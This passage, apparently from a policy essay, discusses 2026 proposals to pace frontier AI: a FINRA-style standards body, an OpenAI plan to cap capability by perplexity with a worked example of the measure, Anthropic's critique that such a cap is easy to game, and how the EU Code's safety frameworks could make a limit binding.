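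In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). The proposal is based on FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA has real power only because federal law requires most brokers to belong to it and a government agency supervises it. Without a similar law, a developer that disliked a decision could leave the new body. Europeans would also have to accept limits set by an American body.

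On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

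To calculate perplexity, a tester takes the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next, then inverts it. If a model gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set the lowest perplexity a model may have.

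Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Such training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a far more dangerous model.

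If the developers found a better measure, they would have the common scale that the Code's drafters gave up on. But a limit on ability is only a proxy for a limit on risk, and an agreement among competitors to hold back their products could also violate antitrust law.

The EU could make such a limit binding without the US government's approval. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all wrote the same limit into the safety frameworks that the Code requires, the AI Office could hold them to it, even though American companies had chosen it. The three companies could still change their frameworks, but they would have to tell the AI Office why. Neither Meta, which has not signed the Code, nor a developer that stayed out of Europe would have to adopt the limit, although that developer's model could endanger Europeans just as much.
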